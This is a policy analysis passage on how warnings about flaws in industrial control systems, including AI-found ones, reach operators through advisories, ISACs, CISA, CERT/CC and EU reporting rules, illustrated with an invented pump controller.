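An operator may have good reasons for not acting on a notice it has read. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) explains that owners often have operational technology built for one critical process, which makes any change disruptive and expensive. A water utility may have to wait months for a planned maintenance stop, and it will want a way to restore the old firmware if the new version causes problems.

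Safety approvals add to the delay. If a controller is part of a certified safety system, new software can require repeating the certification tests. The contractor that installed the equipment may also refuse to support a version it hasn't tried. If the maker no longer supports the product, there may be no update to install.

Many plants have instead relied on keeping outsiders away from the equipment. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) calls this a "walled garden" and notes that it does not secure the systems inside. This approach works reasonably well until somebody connects a controller to the internet for convenience, as the owners of those 45,770 devices did, knowingly or not.

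The share of these operators that install a patch is the wrong measure of a notice's success. A utility that disconnects its pump controller the day it gets the notice and patches it at the spring shutdown has done nearly everything it could be asked to do, but it would count as a failure until spring if success were measured by patched devices.

### What the notice has to contain

Besides the affected versions and the remedy, the utility needs to know whether its own set-up leaves the flaw open to attack, what it can do today and how urgent that is. A notice about the invented pump controller could fit in a short paragraph:

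> Controllers of this model with firmware older than 4.2 accept a malformed login from anyone who can reach them over the network. If yours can be reached from the internet or the office network, block that access today. Local pump control will keep working. Install version 4.2 at your next planned stop. We know of no attacks so far.

Security notices often leave out details like the sentence about local control, and a plant manager may not change the firewall without it. Only the maker, or someone who has tested the device, can write that sentence with confidence. CVE entries don't include it either. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* points out that they give no direct instructions for dealing with a flaw, so operators depend on the maker's advisory.

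The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard format that lets software sort advisories before anyone reads them. A CSAF file lists the affected versions and can indicate separately whether there is a patch, a workaround or another mitigation, or whether the maker plans no fix. A program can then match advisories to a utility's equipment list and pick out those the utility can act on without a shutdown.

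An equipment list doesn't show the components inside each product. If the faulty password check is in a component that several makers bought from one supplier, the utility may own two affected products without the component being named on either label. Searching each product's software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of its components, would find both. The search can also raise false alarms, because a product may contain the component without using the faulty part, so the maker still has to say whether the product is affected. Most old controllers predate SBOMs, and a small utility may not have even the equipment list that these checks depend on.

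### Deciding what comes first

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree for choosing which flaws to deal with first. Researchers at CERT/CC's parent institute developed it as an alternative to ranking flaws by a single severity score. In CISA's version, an organisation answers four questions and gets one of four results. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the usual schedule, "Track*" means also watching it more closely, "Attend" means fixing it sooner than usual, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible.

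Suppose the pump company also sold its controller to a town that uses it to run an ornamental fountain.

| Question | Water utility | Fountain |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | No | No |
| Can an attacker automate the whole attack? | Yes | Yes |
| How much control does the attacker gain? | Total | Total |
| How much harm to the organisation's work and the public? | High | Low |
| Result | Attend | Track |

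If attacks begin, the utility moves to Act and the fountain to Attend. Their ratings differ only because of the last question, which requires knowing what the controller is attached to. A coordinator can answer the first three questions once for everybody, and a sector body that knows its members' plants could perhaps answer the last one for them.

In June 2026 CISA made a simpler version compulsory for federal civilian agencies through a binding operational directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026). The directive ranks flaws by whether outsiders can reach the device, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives partial or total control. CISA publishes its answers to the last three for every CVE entry, and agencies work out the first themselves. Operators outside government can also use CISA's answers for free to sort flaws, which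 is especially useful now that NIST no longer analyses every entry.

Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a security vendor, sorts the 16 possible combinations of the four yes-or-no answers by deadline. An agency has three days to fix a KEV-listed flaw that gives an attacker total control, and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Some other dangerous combinations have the same three-day deadline but don't require that check, and less urgent ones have deadlines of 14 or 60 days. When all four answers are reassuring, the flaw can wait until the next scheduled major upgrade. At one large agency, CISA found that 1% of cases fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade.

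A federal agency running the pump controller with an open internet connection would have three days to fix the flaw, even before any attack. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that taking a system off the internet can change the deadline, which rewards a step the plant can take without stopping its pumps. But if attackers started using the flaw and CISA listed it, the agency would have three days whether or not the controller was online.

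The directive drops SSVC's question about harm to the public. An operator that copied the table unchanged would give a controller at a drinking-water plant and one at a fountain the same deadline. A flaw that a model found last week will also normally score "no" on the KEV question, however dangerous it is.

CISA "strongly encouraged" owners of critical infrastructure to adopt the directive's measures voluntarily, according to AFCEA, an association for military and government communications. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services, is making matching rules mandatory for providers by 7 December 2026, when the directive's deadlines take full effect for agencies.

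Tenable, citing Verizon's annual breach report, says organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV-listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to finish was 43 days, far longer than the directive's three-day deadline. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that people will mistake them for a schedule for every organisation. CISA's guidance also asks agencies to start assessing the most serious cases within two hours of a KEV listing. To do the same, many small utilities would have to reach the one person who knows the system.

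Wiley's more serious objection for plant operators is that the directive doesn't deal with flaws that have no patch. CISA tells agencies to contact it if they have severe difficulty installing a patch. A utility that chooses to apply the directive's deadlines to a fifteen-year-old controller will have to decide for itself what counts as fixed.

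## How well do sector sharing centres (ISACs) reach operators?

Most of the warnings in the field experiments failed because nobody opened them. An ISAC is better placed to reach operators, because its members have given it the addresses of the people who handle security, and most members pay for its messages through fees or a levy. Members probably also open more of the messages. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether they then fix flaws faster than other operators.

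ISACs grew out of Presidential Decision Directive 63, issued in 1998, according to an article on the website of the National Council of ISACs, the centres' joint body. The directive required federal officials to encourage infrastructure companies to set up a centre that would collect security information, remove anything that identified the source, and share the rest with industry and government. It described a single centre and left the design to the companies, which instead built one for each industry, starting with finance in 1999.

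Ownership varies as a result. The National Council of ISACs describes the aviation centre as a non-profit for private aviation companies and the communications centre as a partnership between industry and government. The communications centre is older than the directive and, unlike most ISACs, operates within CISA, according to TeleInfoToday (2026). After Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign that broke into American phone networks, the phone companies wanted to share information directly with one another. MeriTalk reports that eight of them, including AT&T, Verizon and Comcast, launched a private centre, C2 ISAC, on 19 May 2026. Anyone with a notice for the phone companies may now have to send it to both centres.

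Other sectors had too little capacity to share information. In 2023, 25 years after the directive, CSC 2.0's *Revising Public-Private Collaboration to Protect U.S. Critical Infrastructure* recommended developing "functional information-sharing capacity across all sectors". CSC 2.0 continues the work of a congressional commission on cybersecurity.

### From intake to reply

Suppose a coordinator is about to publish the flaw in the invented pump controller and sends WaterISAC a draft of the advisory. An analyst would check that the claim is credible and that water utilities are likely to own the device. Because the draft is written for every industry, it may not mention what happens to the pumps if a utility blocks remote access, so the analyst might ask the maker. The analyst would then choose a TLP label at least as strict as the coordinator's, which determines whether a utility may show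 the notice to the contractor who maintains its controllers. Members would get the notice by email or on a members' website. In sectors with bigger security teams, some members also take a data feed that their software reads directly.

A utility that has blocked the connection and found that its pumps kept running can then tell WaterISAC, which can add this to an updated notice without naming the utility. Other members can use this result from a real plant when deciding whether to block the connection too.

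Members can also supply information about attacks they have seen or flaws they have found. An ISAC can usually pass on these reports with the member's name removed. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre, runs special interest groups in which staff from different companies discuss common problems under the protection of a member agreement.

Some of what ISACs send is ordinary news. The White House announced its Gold Eagle clearinghouse in July 2026, and WaterISAC posted a summary two days later. The summary is useful to a utility manager who doesn't follow Washington, but it doesn't identify anything for them to fix.

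### Four centres compared

Finance, electricity, health and water have some of the best-known ISACs. They differ most in who pays and who may join.

| Centre | Members | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms, in many countries | Membership fees |
| E-ISAC | Companies that own or run parts of the North American grid | The budget of the grid's reliability regulator, which charges the industry |
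| Health-ISAC | Hospitals, health insurers, drug companies and makers of medical devices | Membership fees |
| WaterISAC | Water and wastewater utilities | Dues that rise with the number of people a utility serves |

A large bank in FS-ISAC has analysts who can take a technical description of a flaw and search the bank's systems for it the same day. Many water utilities have no security staff, so they need a short paragraph that gives them one thing to do today. WaterISAC therefore has to do work that a bank would do for itself, and pay for it out of the dues of much poorer members.

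Health-ISAC's members include both manufacturers and operators. When a flaw is found in an infusion pump, the company that built the pump and the hospitals that use it may both be members, so the centre can ask the company what to tell the hospitals. It also sends targeted alerts to organisations whose internet-facing systems appear vulnerable. These alerts resemble the researchers' emails in the field experiments, except that the recipients are more likely to know the sender.

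In Cybersecurity Dive's *ISACs confront AI's promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*, Health-ISAC's president, Denise Anderson, says the centre is looking into whether AI could speed up its alerts and compile its daily reports from public sources. Anderson also chairs the National Council of ISACs, which was considering a working group on the responsible use of AI. With more than 300 new flaws published a day, members would probably benefit more from help sorting them than from faster alerts.

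The centre for state and local governments, MS-ISAC, has gone further, though federal support for it has shrunk. In September 2026 its parent organisation, the Center for Internet Security, announced a pilot with OpenAI, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). Participants will use OpenAI's technology to look for flaws in their own systems and decide which to fix first. Deciding what to fix first depends on knowing what a government owns, which a national notice can't take into account. The pilot will also produce findings that somebody has to act on, and many of these governments have fewer than five security employees.

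Some advice to electricity operators on AI-found flaws has left out their sharing centre, E-ISAC. After Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, Power Magazine's *Project Glasswing* recommended eight actions to grid operators, none of which involved E-ISAC. They included assigning staff to follow the project's publications and asking control-system suppliers whether they scanned their products with AI and how quickly they released patches. One magazine's advice doesn't show that utilities ignore the centre. However, E-ISAC's analysts could do both tasks once for all utilities, and a supplier would find it harder to ignore the whole industry than one rural utility.

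### Plant knowledge and anonymous reports

IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* (2025) argues that how a threat appears and how to reduce it both depend on the sector. The fountain example partly supports this, because the same controller got a different SSVC rating there than at the water utility. WaterISAC's analysts would know that their members use the controller for drinking water. They might also know that the same company's cheaper model is common at small plants and has no local control panel, so cutting its connection could stop the pumps.

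Trust matters more when members send information to the centre. A utility that has been attacked has good reason to keep quiet, since the news might alarm customers or lead to lawsuits. If it can report anonymously through an ISAC, other members learn that attackers are using the flaw, perhaps before CISA adds it to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. In the SSVC example, that fact alone changed the water utility's decision from "Attend" to "Act".

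Anonymity matters much less when reporting the flaw itself, because AI developers and security researchers usually want credit for what they find. They also have other ways to reach the product's maker.

### Fees, silent members and missing makers

Fees keep some operators out, often those with no other source of warnings. A centre could make its most urgent notices free and label them TLP:CLEAR. But if everything useful is free, members have less reason to pay for the analysts who write it.

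Another common complaint is that most members read reports but few contribute them. Members have little incentive to contribute because the benefits go to others. For example, writing up an attempted attack might take a utility four hours and save 400 other members an hour each, without saving the utility any time.

Underreporting matters less when many members notice the same attack. Suppose each utility that notices an attack has a 5% chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. If n utilities notice, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. For 60 utilities this is about 95%, so an ISAC whose members rarely report would still probably hear about a widespread attack. For three utilities it is 14%, so the ISAC would probably miss the first use of a new flaw against a few carefully chosen plants.

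Members' silence matters much less for notices about AI-found flaws, because those findings come from AI developers, researchers and manufacturers outside the sector, and the ISAC doesn't depend on members for them. A member that reads the notice and blocks the connection has followed its advice, even if it never replies.

Many ISACs have few ties to the companies that make their members' equipment, which is a more serious weakness for this purpose. If an AI developer reports an unpatched flaw to WaterISAC, the centre has to find the maker or pass the report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported in April 2026 that the US government is typically the go-between for big technology vendors and utilities. The ISAC therefore depends on someone else to learn of a flaw before the public does. IT-ISAC and Health-ISAC are better placed because makers belong to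 both.

Some flaws cross sectors. If a supplier sold the faulty password check to makers of pump controllers, hospital ventilation systems and substation equipment, at least three ISACs would need to send a notice. IT-ISAC says the centres already exchange threat information through the National Council, but three sets of analysts would still have to write three notices and release them at the same time. If the health notice went out on Monday and the water notice on Wednesday, attackers would have two days to work out that the pump controllers have the same flaw.

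### What counts as evidence that an ISAC works

Deloitte (2023) spent six months talking with members of sharing groups in the Americas, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region to learn about roughly 50 ISACs. It was enthusiastic about the model and proposed that Australian industries adopt it. Members can explain how the centres work and why they value them, but talking to members is a poor way to find out whether the centres protect anyone, since an operator who found the notices useless has probably left, and one who couldn't afford membership never joined.

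The popularity of ISACs doesn't necessarily mean they are effective, because governments and companies also like setting them up as a cheaper and less controversial alternative to regulation. IT-ISAC cites this popularity as evidence in their favour. It says that people saw ISACs as "ineffective" not long ago, but now their instinct is to create another one whenever they notice a gap in information sharing.

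In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the White House's cyber office define outcome measures for information sharing. It also asked CISA to assess whether the existing mix of central and sector-based methods was the best one. Without outcome measures, a centre can count the notices it sent and the members who opened them, but not the controllers that members took off the internet.

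Comparing members with non-members wouldn't show whether ISAC membership makes operators patch faster, because a utility that pays dues and reads security notices probably also patches faster for other reasons. The French maritime trial came closer to a fair test, but it was too small.

Before hiring more analysts, an ISAC could test whether a call from a familiar analyst adds anything to an emailed notice. It could hardly withhold an urgent notice from members who had paid for it, so it can't have a control group that gets nothing. Instead, it could email every member and then phone a random half of those who own the affected device. A week later it would ask all the owners whether they had blocked access, and compare the two halves. Some wouldn't answer, and those who had done nothing might be the least willing to say so, so the ISAC should also check with an outside scan where the device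 is visible from the internet.

### Does E-ISAC's regulator keep utilities quiet?

E-ISAC is a division of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the non-profit regulator that writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. The standards cover cybersecurity, and utilities that break them can face large fines. A utility might therefore hesitate to tell E-ISAC anything that would interest a NERC auditor.

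NERC's policy bars E-ISAC staff from reporting possible violations they learn about in their work to the people who enforce the standards, and E-ISAC describes itself as organisationally isolated from enforcement. This protects what a utility tells the centre, but doesn't help if an auditor finds the same problem independently. A nervous company lawyer may also not want to rely on a separation between two parts of the same organisation.

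A utility reveals nothing by receiving a notice about a flaw, but its reply could reveal a violation of NERC's patching standard. Often, a utility can say that it has forty affected controllers and can't patch them until spring without admitting a violation. The standard gives the utilities it covers 35 days to assess a new security patch, and another 35 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk without it. A utility with such a plan can therefore have unpatched controllers and still be in compliance. A utility that never assessed the patch would be admitting a violation, so it is the most likely to keep quiet, even though it most needs help.

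Another NERC standard requires covered utilities to report certain security incidents to E-ISAC, so the centre's link to the regulator brings it some information that a purely voluntary body might never get. Because the total number of reports includes these mandatory ones, it can't show whether utilities hold back. Testing that would mean comparing only the voluntary reports with those in a similar industry whose ISAC has no regulator above it, and no other industry is very similar.

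E-ISAC's funding also comes through NERC, the regulator, so utilities don't have to pay a membership fee and E-ISAC can offer its service to the whole industry. Notices about AI-found flaws mostly go from the centre to utilities, so for these notices broad access probably matters more than any information members withhold.

Free membership doesn't give everyone the same service. In testimony to a House subcommittee in December 2025, Ball (2025), E-ISAC's chief executive, asked Congress to adequately fund programmes that help smaller utilities and oil and gas companies get critical intelligence. One would expand CRISP, which monitors traffic at participating utilities' network boundaries for signs of attack. Ball also asked Congress to renew the 2015 law that protects companies when they share security information.

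### An ISAC for AI

In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security together with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber office. Its purpose would be to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across the critical infrastructure sectors. (The name wasn't new. ITSPmagazine's *Redefining CyberSecurity* had already interviewed the executive director of another organisation called AI-ISAC.)

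The phrase "AI-security threat" covers both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, and expected it to deal with sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. A flaw that a model finds in an ordinary pump controller doesn't fit easily into that list, because the controller contains no AI and may not have been attacked yet. The AI-ISAC might still have passed on such findings, since AI developers would have belonged to it, but the plan didn't give it that job.

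IT-ISAC objected to a new centre within weeks of the plan's publication, arguing that AI is one of many tools attackers use. It pointed out that there is no ISAC for phishing or malware, and that the government can already send any intelligence about AI threats to the existing centres. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since AI developers who joined a new centre might have less reason to join or stay in IT-ISAC. But the plan makes a similar point when it says that federal agencies should share known AI vulnerabilities through "existing cyber vulnerability sharing mechanisms".

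Officials seem to have taken the worry about duplication seriously. At an industry conference in February 2026, Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, said the government didn't want to set up something too similar to what companies already had. According to CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*, his main concern was a government body running in parallel with industry's efforts instead of coordinating with them. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes him telling reporters that the proposal was "a pre-decisional memo right now", with several options still open and no timeline.

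The AI-ISAC doesn't appear to have opened by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the government has created Gold Eagle, which Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes as formally bringing AI developers and essential services together to share the flaws that advanced AI finds. Sharing these flaws was the AI-ISAC's most obvious use for operators, though the plan never said so explicitly. Some organisation would still need to handle threats to AI systems themselves.

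The Department of Homeland Security, which was supposed to lead the AI-ISAC, has also lost capacity and perhaps influence. In 2025 Cybersecurity Dive warned that layoffs at the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, could make a project like this harder to run. Cybersecurity Dive's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported in November that CISA was missing from public discussions of the president's new AI task force.

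Another proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA leading its cybersecurity, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). Data centres and AI developers would then have their own sector, and an ISAC for it would be much more like those of other sectors. But it would mainly protect AI companies, and a water utility would still have to wait for information from WaterISAC.

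### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

Some of the largest operators have decided that separate sector centres aren't enough. In February 2026 nine of them, including JPMorgan Chase, AT&T and Southern Company, launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI), a non-profit that grew out of a working group for finance, energy and telecommunications. Ben Flatgard, its chairman at the time, told Utility Dive that operators had "gotten really good within our silos" but depended on one another for essential services. They were also responding to cutbacks by the Trump administration, which had shrunk CISA and abolished the council in which companies and officials could meet privately.

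The alliance's plan has four parts, which members were to begin over the following 18 months. They will map the organisations and technologies that several sectors depend on, and work out who makes decisions when several emergencies hit at once. They will also support government action against attackers, partly through more information sharing, and advise on legislation. The mapping is the most relevant part for AI-found flaws. If it covered individual components, it could show that the faulty password check is in hospitals and substations as well as water plants before anyone sends a notice. However, Utility Dive's examples, such as GPS satellites and undersea cables, are much larger than individual components.

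By the end of September the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure had grown to nearly fifty companies in communications, energy, finance, information technology, transport and water. Its members include the chief executives of Microsoft, Google and Cisco, so it brings together some of the biggest software makers and operators. It says it will study the cyber risk that language models create, set up processes to fix vulnerabilities, and find an ongoing way to make open-source code safer. These aims are sensible, but the alliance didn't explain in its September announcement how it would achieve any of them.

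ACI is an unlikely route for the notices. Its leaders want a limited number of members with the resources to contribute, and it offers everyone else "best practices and practical insights". In November it published guidance that chief executives should rank their most important assets and rehearse response and recovery (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*). A utility that did this would handle a flaw in its pump controller better, but it would still need to learn about the flaw from someone else.

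HSToday's *Amid Rising Cyber and Physical Threats, Center for Cross-Sector Coordination Launches* (2026) announced another new industry-led non-profit like ACI in April, with members from sectors including energy, transport, healthcare and chemicals. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, whose sector isn't among ACI's six, warned that duplicating or bypassing the ISACs "would risk confusion for operators". Flatgard says ACI doesn't want to duplicate them. If ACI ever sends out notices, it could tell a water utility to patch at once while WaterISAC tells the same utility to block remote access and wait for the spring shutdown.

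## What can national CERTs and cybersecurity agencies do?

ISACs usually learn about a new flaw from someone else, often a national cybersecurity agency. These agencies can contact manufacturers, publish public advisories and, in the United States, compel an internet provider to name the owner of a vulnerable device. They are less effective at warning operators early. The US agency, CISA, has also lost more than a quarter of its staff since January 2025.

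### From report to advisory

If the pump company doesn't answer, the researcher who found the flaw in its controller can ask CERT/CC for help. An analyst checks the report and decides whether to take the case. CERT/CC may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy, which becomes more likely as AI models produce more reports. The researcher would then have to keep trying to reach the company alone.

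If CERT/CC takes the case, it contacts the maker and sets a publication date, typically 45 days after it first tries to make contact. That is half the time Anthropic normally allows. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes on that date even if there is no patch. It may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC argues that researchers who see no responsible way to publish often feel they must release the details themselves to force the maker to act.

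If the maker replies, CERT/CC helps it develop and test the patch. If possible, they also give the patch privately to downstream makers, the companies that build the flawed component into their own products. In the pump case, these would be the other controller companies that bought the faulty password check. If the maker never replies, CERT/CC still tries to warn the downstream makers, sends a last reminder and publishes.

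CISA handles its own cases with Idaho National Laboratory. According to Bean, the laboratory's team takes reports from researchers and makers, receives findings from CISA's analysts and searches public sources for flaws. Once the team has checked that a flaw is new and the maker has confirmed it, the analyst tries to get the researcher to test the patch or mitigation. The researcher and the maker review the draft advisory. A CVE number is also assigned during the process, preferably by the maker if it has the authority. CISA then posts the advisory on its website and sends a record to the CVE catalogue.

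Most operators first hear of the flaw at this point. The table shows who learns of it when CERT/CC runs the case.

| Who | When they learn of the flaw |
|---|---|
| The maker | As soon as CERT/CC can reach it |
| Downstream makers | During the embargo |
| Operators that CERT/CC trusts and believes to be at risk | Possibly during the embargo |
| All other operators | On publication, typically around day 45 |

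CERT/CC's policy explicitly allows it to warn critical infrastructure sites early. But to do so for the pump controller, it would need to know which utilities own one. A case in VINCE, the platform where coordinators and makers discuss flaws, lists its participants but not the makers' customers.

VINCE is also a poor way to warn a utility. Everyone in a case can see the whole discussion, including, according to CERT/CC, posts from before they joined. This helps a second maker that needs to reproduce the attack, but it would give a utility attack details it doesn't need. CISA and its partners also warn in their July 2026 guide that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. A coordinator that wanted to warn utilities early would do better to send them a separate notice.

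This is how VINCE worked before the White House announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse built on it.

### What a public agency can offer

CISA's public advisories are free, so a utility that can't afford WaterISAC's dues can read the same ones as the country's largest power company. The Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2024), a review of CISA's help with operational technology, found that users credited CISA's industrial advisories with keeping them informed of threats and helping them find flaws in their own systems, though these users were already reading the advisories.

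A government agency also has more standing with makers than an unknown researcher. One organisation told GAO that CISA was an excellent partner in coordinating disclosure and could help contact affected makers. But CISA can't make a company write a patch. Its officials told GAO that they have no authority to enforce a timetable, and that some makers can't realistically meet a fixed deadline because they have to change complex code or test the patch at length.

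Agencies work with their counterparts abroad, which matters because a utility's equipment may be made in another country. If the pump company were Japanese, CISA could ask Japan's coordination centre, JPCERT/CC, to contact it in Japanese. The July guide came from agencies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. An ISAC could build similar contacts, but it would need them in every country where its members' equipment is made.

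CISA's most unusual power is the administrative subpoena, which can require an internet provider to identify a customer. In the field experiments, warnings about exposed power-grid devices got no further than the providers. According to GAO, CISA may use the power when it finds a specific flaw in an internet-connected system, has reason to believe the system relates to critical infrastructure, and can't identify the owner itself. The power is useless for a controller hidden behind a firewall. Officials also told GAO that keeping the service adequately staffed was a continual challenge.

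Agencies may also know what attackers want. CISA investigates break-ins across all sectors and works with the National Security Agency, so it may learn that a foreign government is interested in water plants before any utility notices an attack. An ISAC mostly sees what its members choose to report. A 2022 law will require many operators to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours, which should help the agency learn of more attacks, but CISA was still finalising the regulation to implement it in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

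### A list of flaws already used in attacks

CISA uses some of what it learns about attacks to maintain the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. It adds a flaw when the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and owners can take a clear action, such as installing an update or disconnecting the product. A researcher's working exploit doesn't count as evidence, and neither does someone scanning the internet for vulnerable devices.

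The catalogue is useful because it lists only flaws that criminals or spies have used, so an operator facing 100,000 new flaws a year can start with that small fraction. But it can't protect the first victims, because CISA can list the pump controller's flaw only after attackers have used it against a plant, someone has noticed, and the evidence has reached the agency.

The evidence may never appear for old industrial equipment. GAO notes that some older devices can't log the commands they receive, which makes malicious activity harder to detect. If an attacker stopped a pump with a malformed login, the utility might blame a faulty controller and replace it. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is therefore less reassuring for a pump controller than for an email server, which normally keeps records and has far more people watching it.

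CISA could also list flaws it expects attackers to use. But it would sometimes guess wrong, and federal agencies may have only three days to deal with a listed flaw. For a flaw with no known attacks, operators can instead use CISA's published assessments of whether attacks can be automated and how much control they would give an attacker.

### Fewer people at CISA

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025, 2,540 that May and 2,389 by the latest count, given at a congressional hearing in March 2026, according to MeriTalk. That is an overall fall of 28%. Utility Dive puts the loss at more than a third, but it cites an internal report of at least 998 people quitting, being laid off or being transferred, which is about 30% of the January 2025 workforce. The net fall is smaller than that, perhaps because CISA hired some people in the meantime.

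Some of the losses came during government shutdowns. During one in October 2025, the Department of Homeland Security laid off about 176 people. Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025) reported that many or all of them seemed to work at CISA. When the department faced another shutdown in February 2026, Defense One's *CISA to furlough most of its workforce under impending DHS shutdown* (2026) reported that about a third of CISA's staff would keep working.

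In January 2026 CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, told Congress that "we have the staff that we need". In March the new acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress that CISA had 1,000 vacancies and had furloughed about 60% of its workforce. Six members of a highly technical team that hunts for intruders had resigned in one day, according to The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations*.

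During that shutdown, CISA kept its round-the-clock operations centre open and continued to share information about critical flaws, but it cut back or paused assessments, joint planning and work with operators. It would probably still have published an advisory about the pump controller. But a small utility that doesn't read advisories needs someone to call it, and CISA was doing less of that kind of direct work with operators.

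CISA also lost some of its links to industry. In March 2025 the homeland security secretary abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), where companies and officials could meet privately for nearly two decades, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank (FDD 2026). Industry representatives said their sectors then stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive. The department has since approved a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, which CISA was still setting up in September. The administration also closed offices that managed partnerships with states, businesses and foreign allies, and ended federal funding for MS-ISAC, which led many local governments to leave it.

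CISA is now trying to rebuild. In September 2026 it had about 250 prospective employees waiting for clearance and was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The regional staff phone operators about vulnerable devices, so this is a sensible place to start. In November President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, as director, after CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent one (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*).

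The administration's plans conflict, however. In June the homeland security secretary said rebuilding the workforce would take roughly a year after the Senate confirmed a director. But the administration's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate nearly 900 more CISA posts, according to an August letter from House Democrats (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026).

The lawmakers' letter asks GAO to investigate how staffing cuts have affected CISA's services, because little is known about the effects. Headcount is at best a rough guide to them, since much of the work on disclosure cases is done by Idaho National Laboratory staff, who aren't CISA employees. One departure can also matter more than fifty others. Those who have left include David Stern, the driving force behind one of CISA's ransomware notification programmes, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of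 CISA staffing cuts*.

Gottumukkala told Congress that in 2025 CISA published more than 1,600 security products and shared more than 2,500 reports on threats and incidents. CISA's figures show that it was still publishing and sharing information, but not whether any operator fixed a flaw as a result.

### Complaints that predate the cuts

Some complaints about CISA are older than its staffing crisis. In March 2021 GAO published a review based partly on interviews with government and industry representatives from the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. HSToday reports that representatives from 14 of the sectors described problems coordinating with the agency. Five said it was slow to respond, three said it distributed information unevenly, and three said they couldn't get actionable intelligence, according to WorkScoop. The most common complaints, each from seven representatives, were that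 CISA's reorganisation was confusing and that it didn't involve them in writing guidance.

GAO's March 2024 review is more relevant to flaws in industrial equipment. GAO questioned 13 organisations outside the federal government that used CISA's services for operational technology. Twelve described good experiences, and seven also described bad ones. One said that flaws reported through CISA often took more than a year to become public, because CISA waits for the manufacturer's patch and believes it can't force the manufacturer to issue one.

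CISA called this inaccurate. It told GAO that it has a 45-day disclosure policy and that when a maker or researcher stops responding, it agrees on a suitable timeline with the remaining parties. Both accounts could be true, since a policy can set 45 days as the norm while letting difficult cases run much longer. CISA could settle the matter by publishing how long each case took from first report to advisory. A year's wait would be more worrying now than in 2024, since other people with AI models might well find the same flaw in the meantime.

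GAO also heard that CISA had accidentally added a security researcher to an email thread about a flaw the researcher knew nothing about. CISA admitted that such mistakes happen and recommended using its secure platform instead of email. The platform would help, but someone would still have to choose the right participants.

The review also found a shortage of specialists. In November 2023, CISA had four employees and five contractors to respond to attacks on operational technology. Its officials considered this too few to handle significant attacks in several places at once. Between 2019 and May 2023, CISA completed only 125 of 572 requested design reviews of operators' industrial networks, although some of those who asked weren't eligible.

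GAO's 13 organisations were three industry councils, seven makers of operational technology and four research organisations, with one counted as both a maker and a research organisation. None was simply a utility or a hospital, so their answers are better evidence about reporting flaws to CISA than about receiving its notices. However, four of the seven federal agencies in the review had concerns about coordinating with CISA, including that it shared information ineffectively with operators.

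GAO made four recommendations, all still listed as open on its website. One is for CISA to measure how well its operational technology products and services work for the people who use them. At the time of the review, CISA had shown that it did this for only one of the 13, its training. More staff could shorten the delays, but without such measurements CISA won't know whether its advisories help operators.

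### The EU's duty to report exploited flaws

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to notify the authorities when they learn that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in a product they sell in the EU. The duty covers most hardware and software that connects to a network or another device, wherever the manufacturer is based. It doesn't cover medical devices, which have their own EU rules.

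| Deadline | What the manufacturer has to send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | An early warning |
| 72 hours after learning of it | General details of the product, the flaw and the attack, and any steps that users can take |
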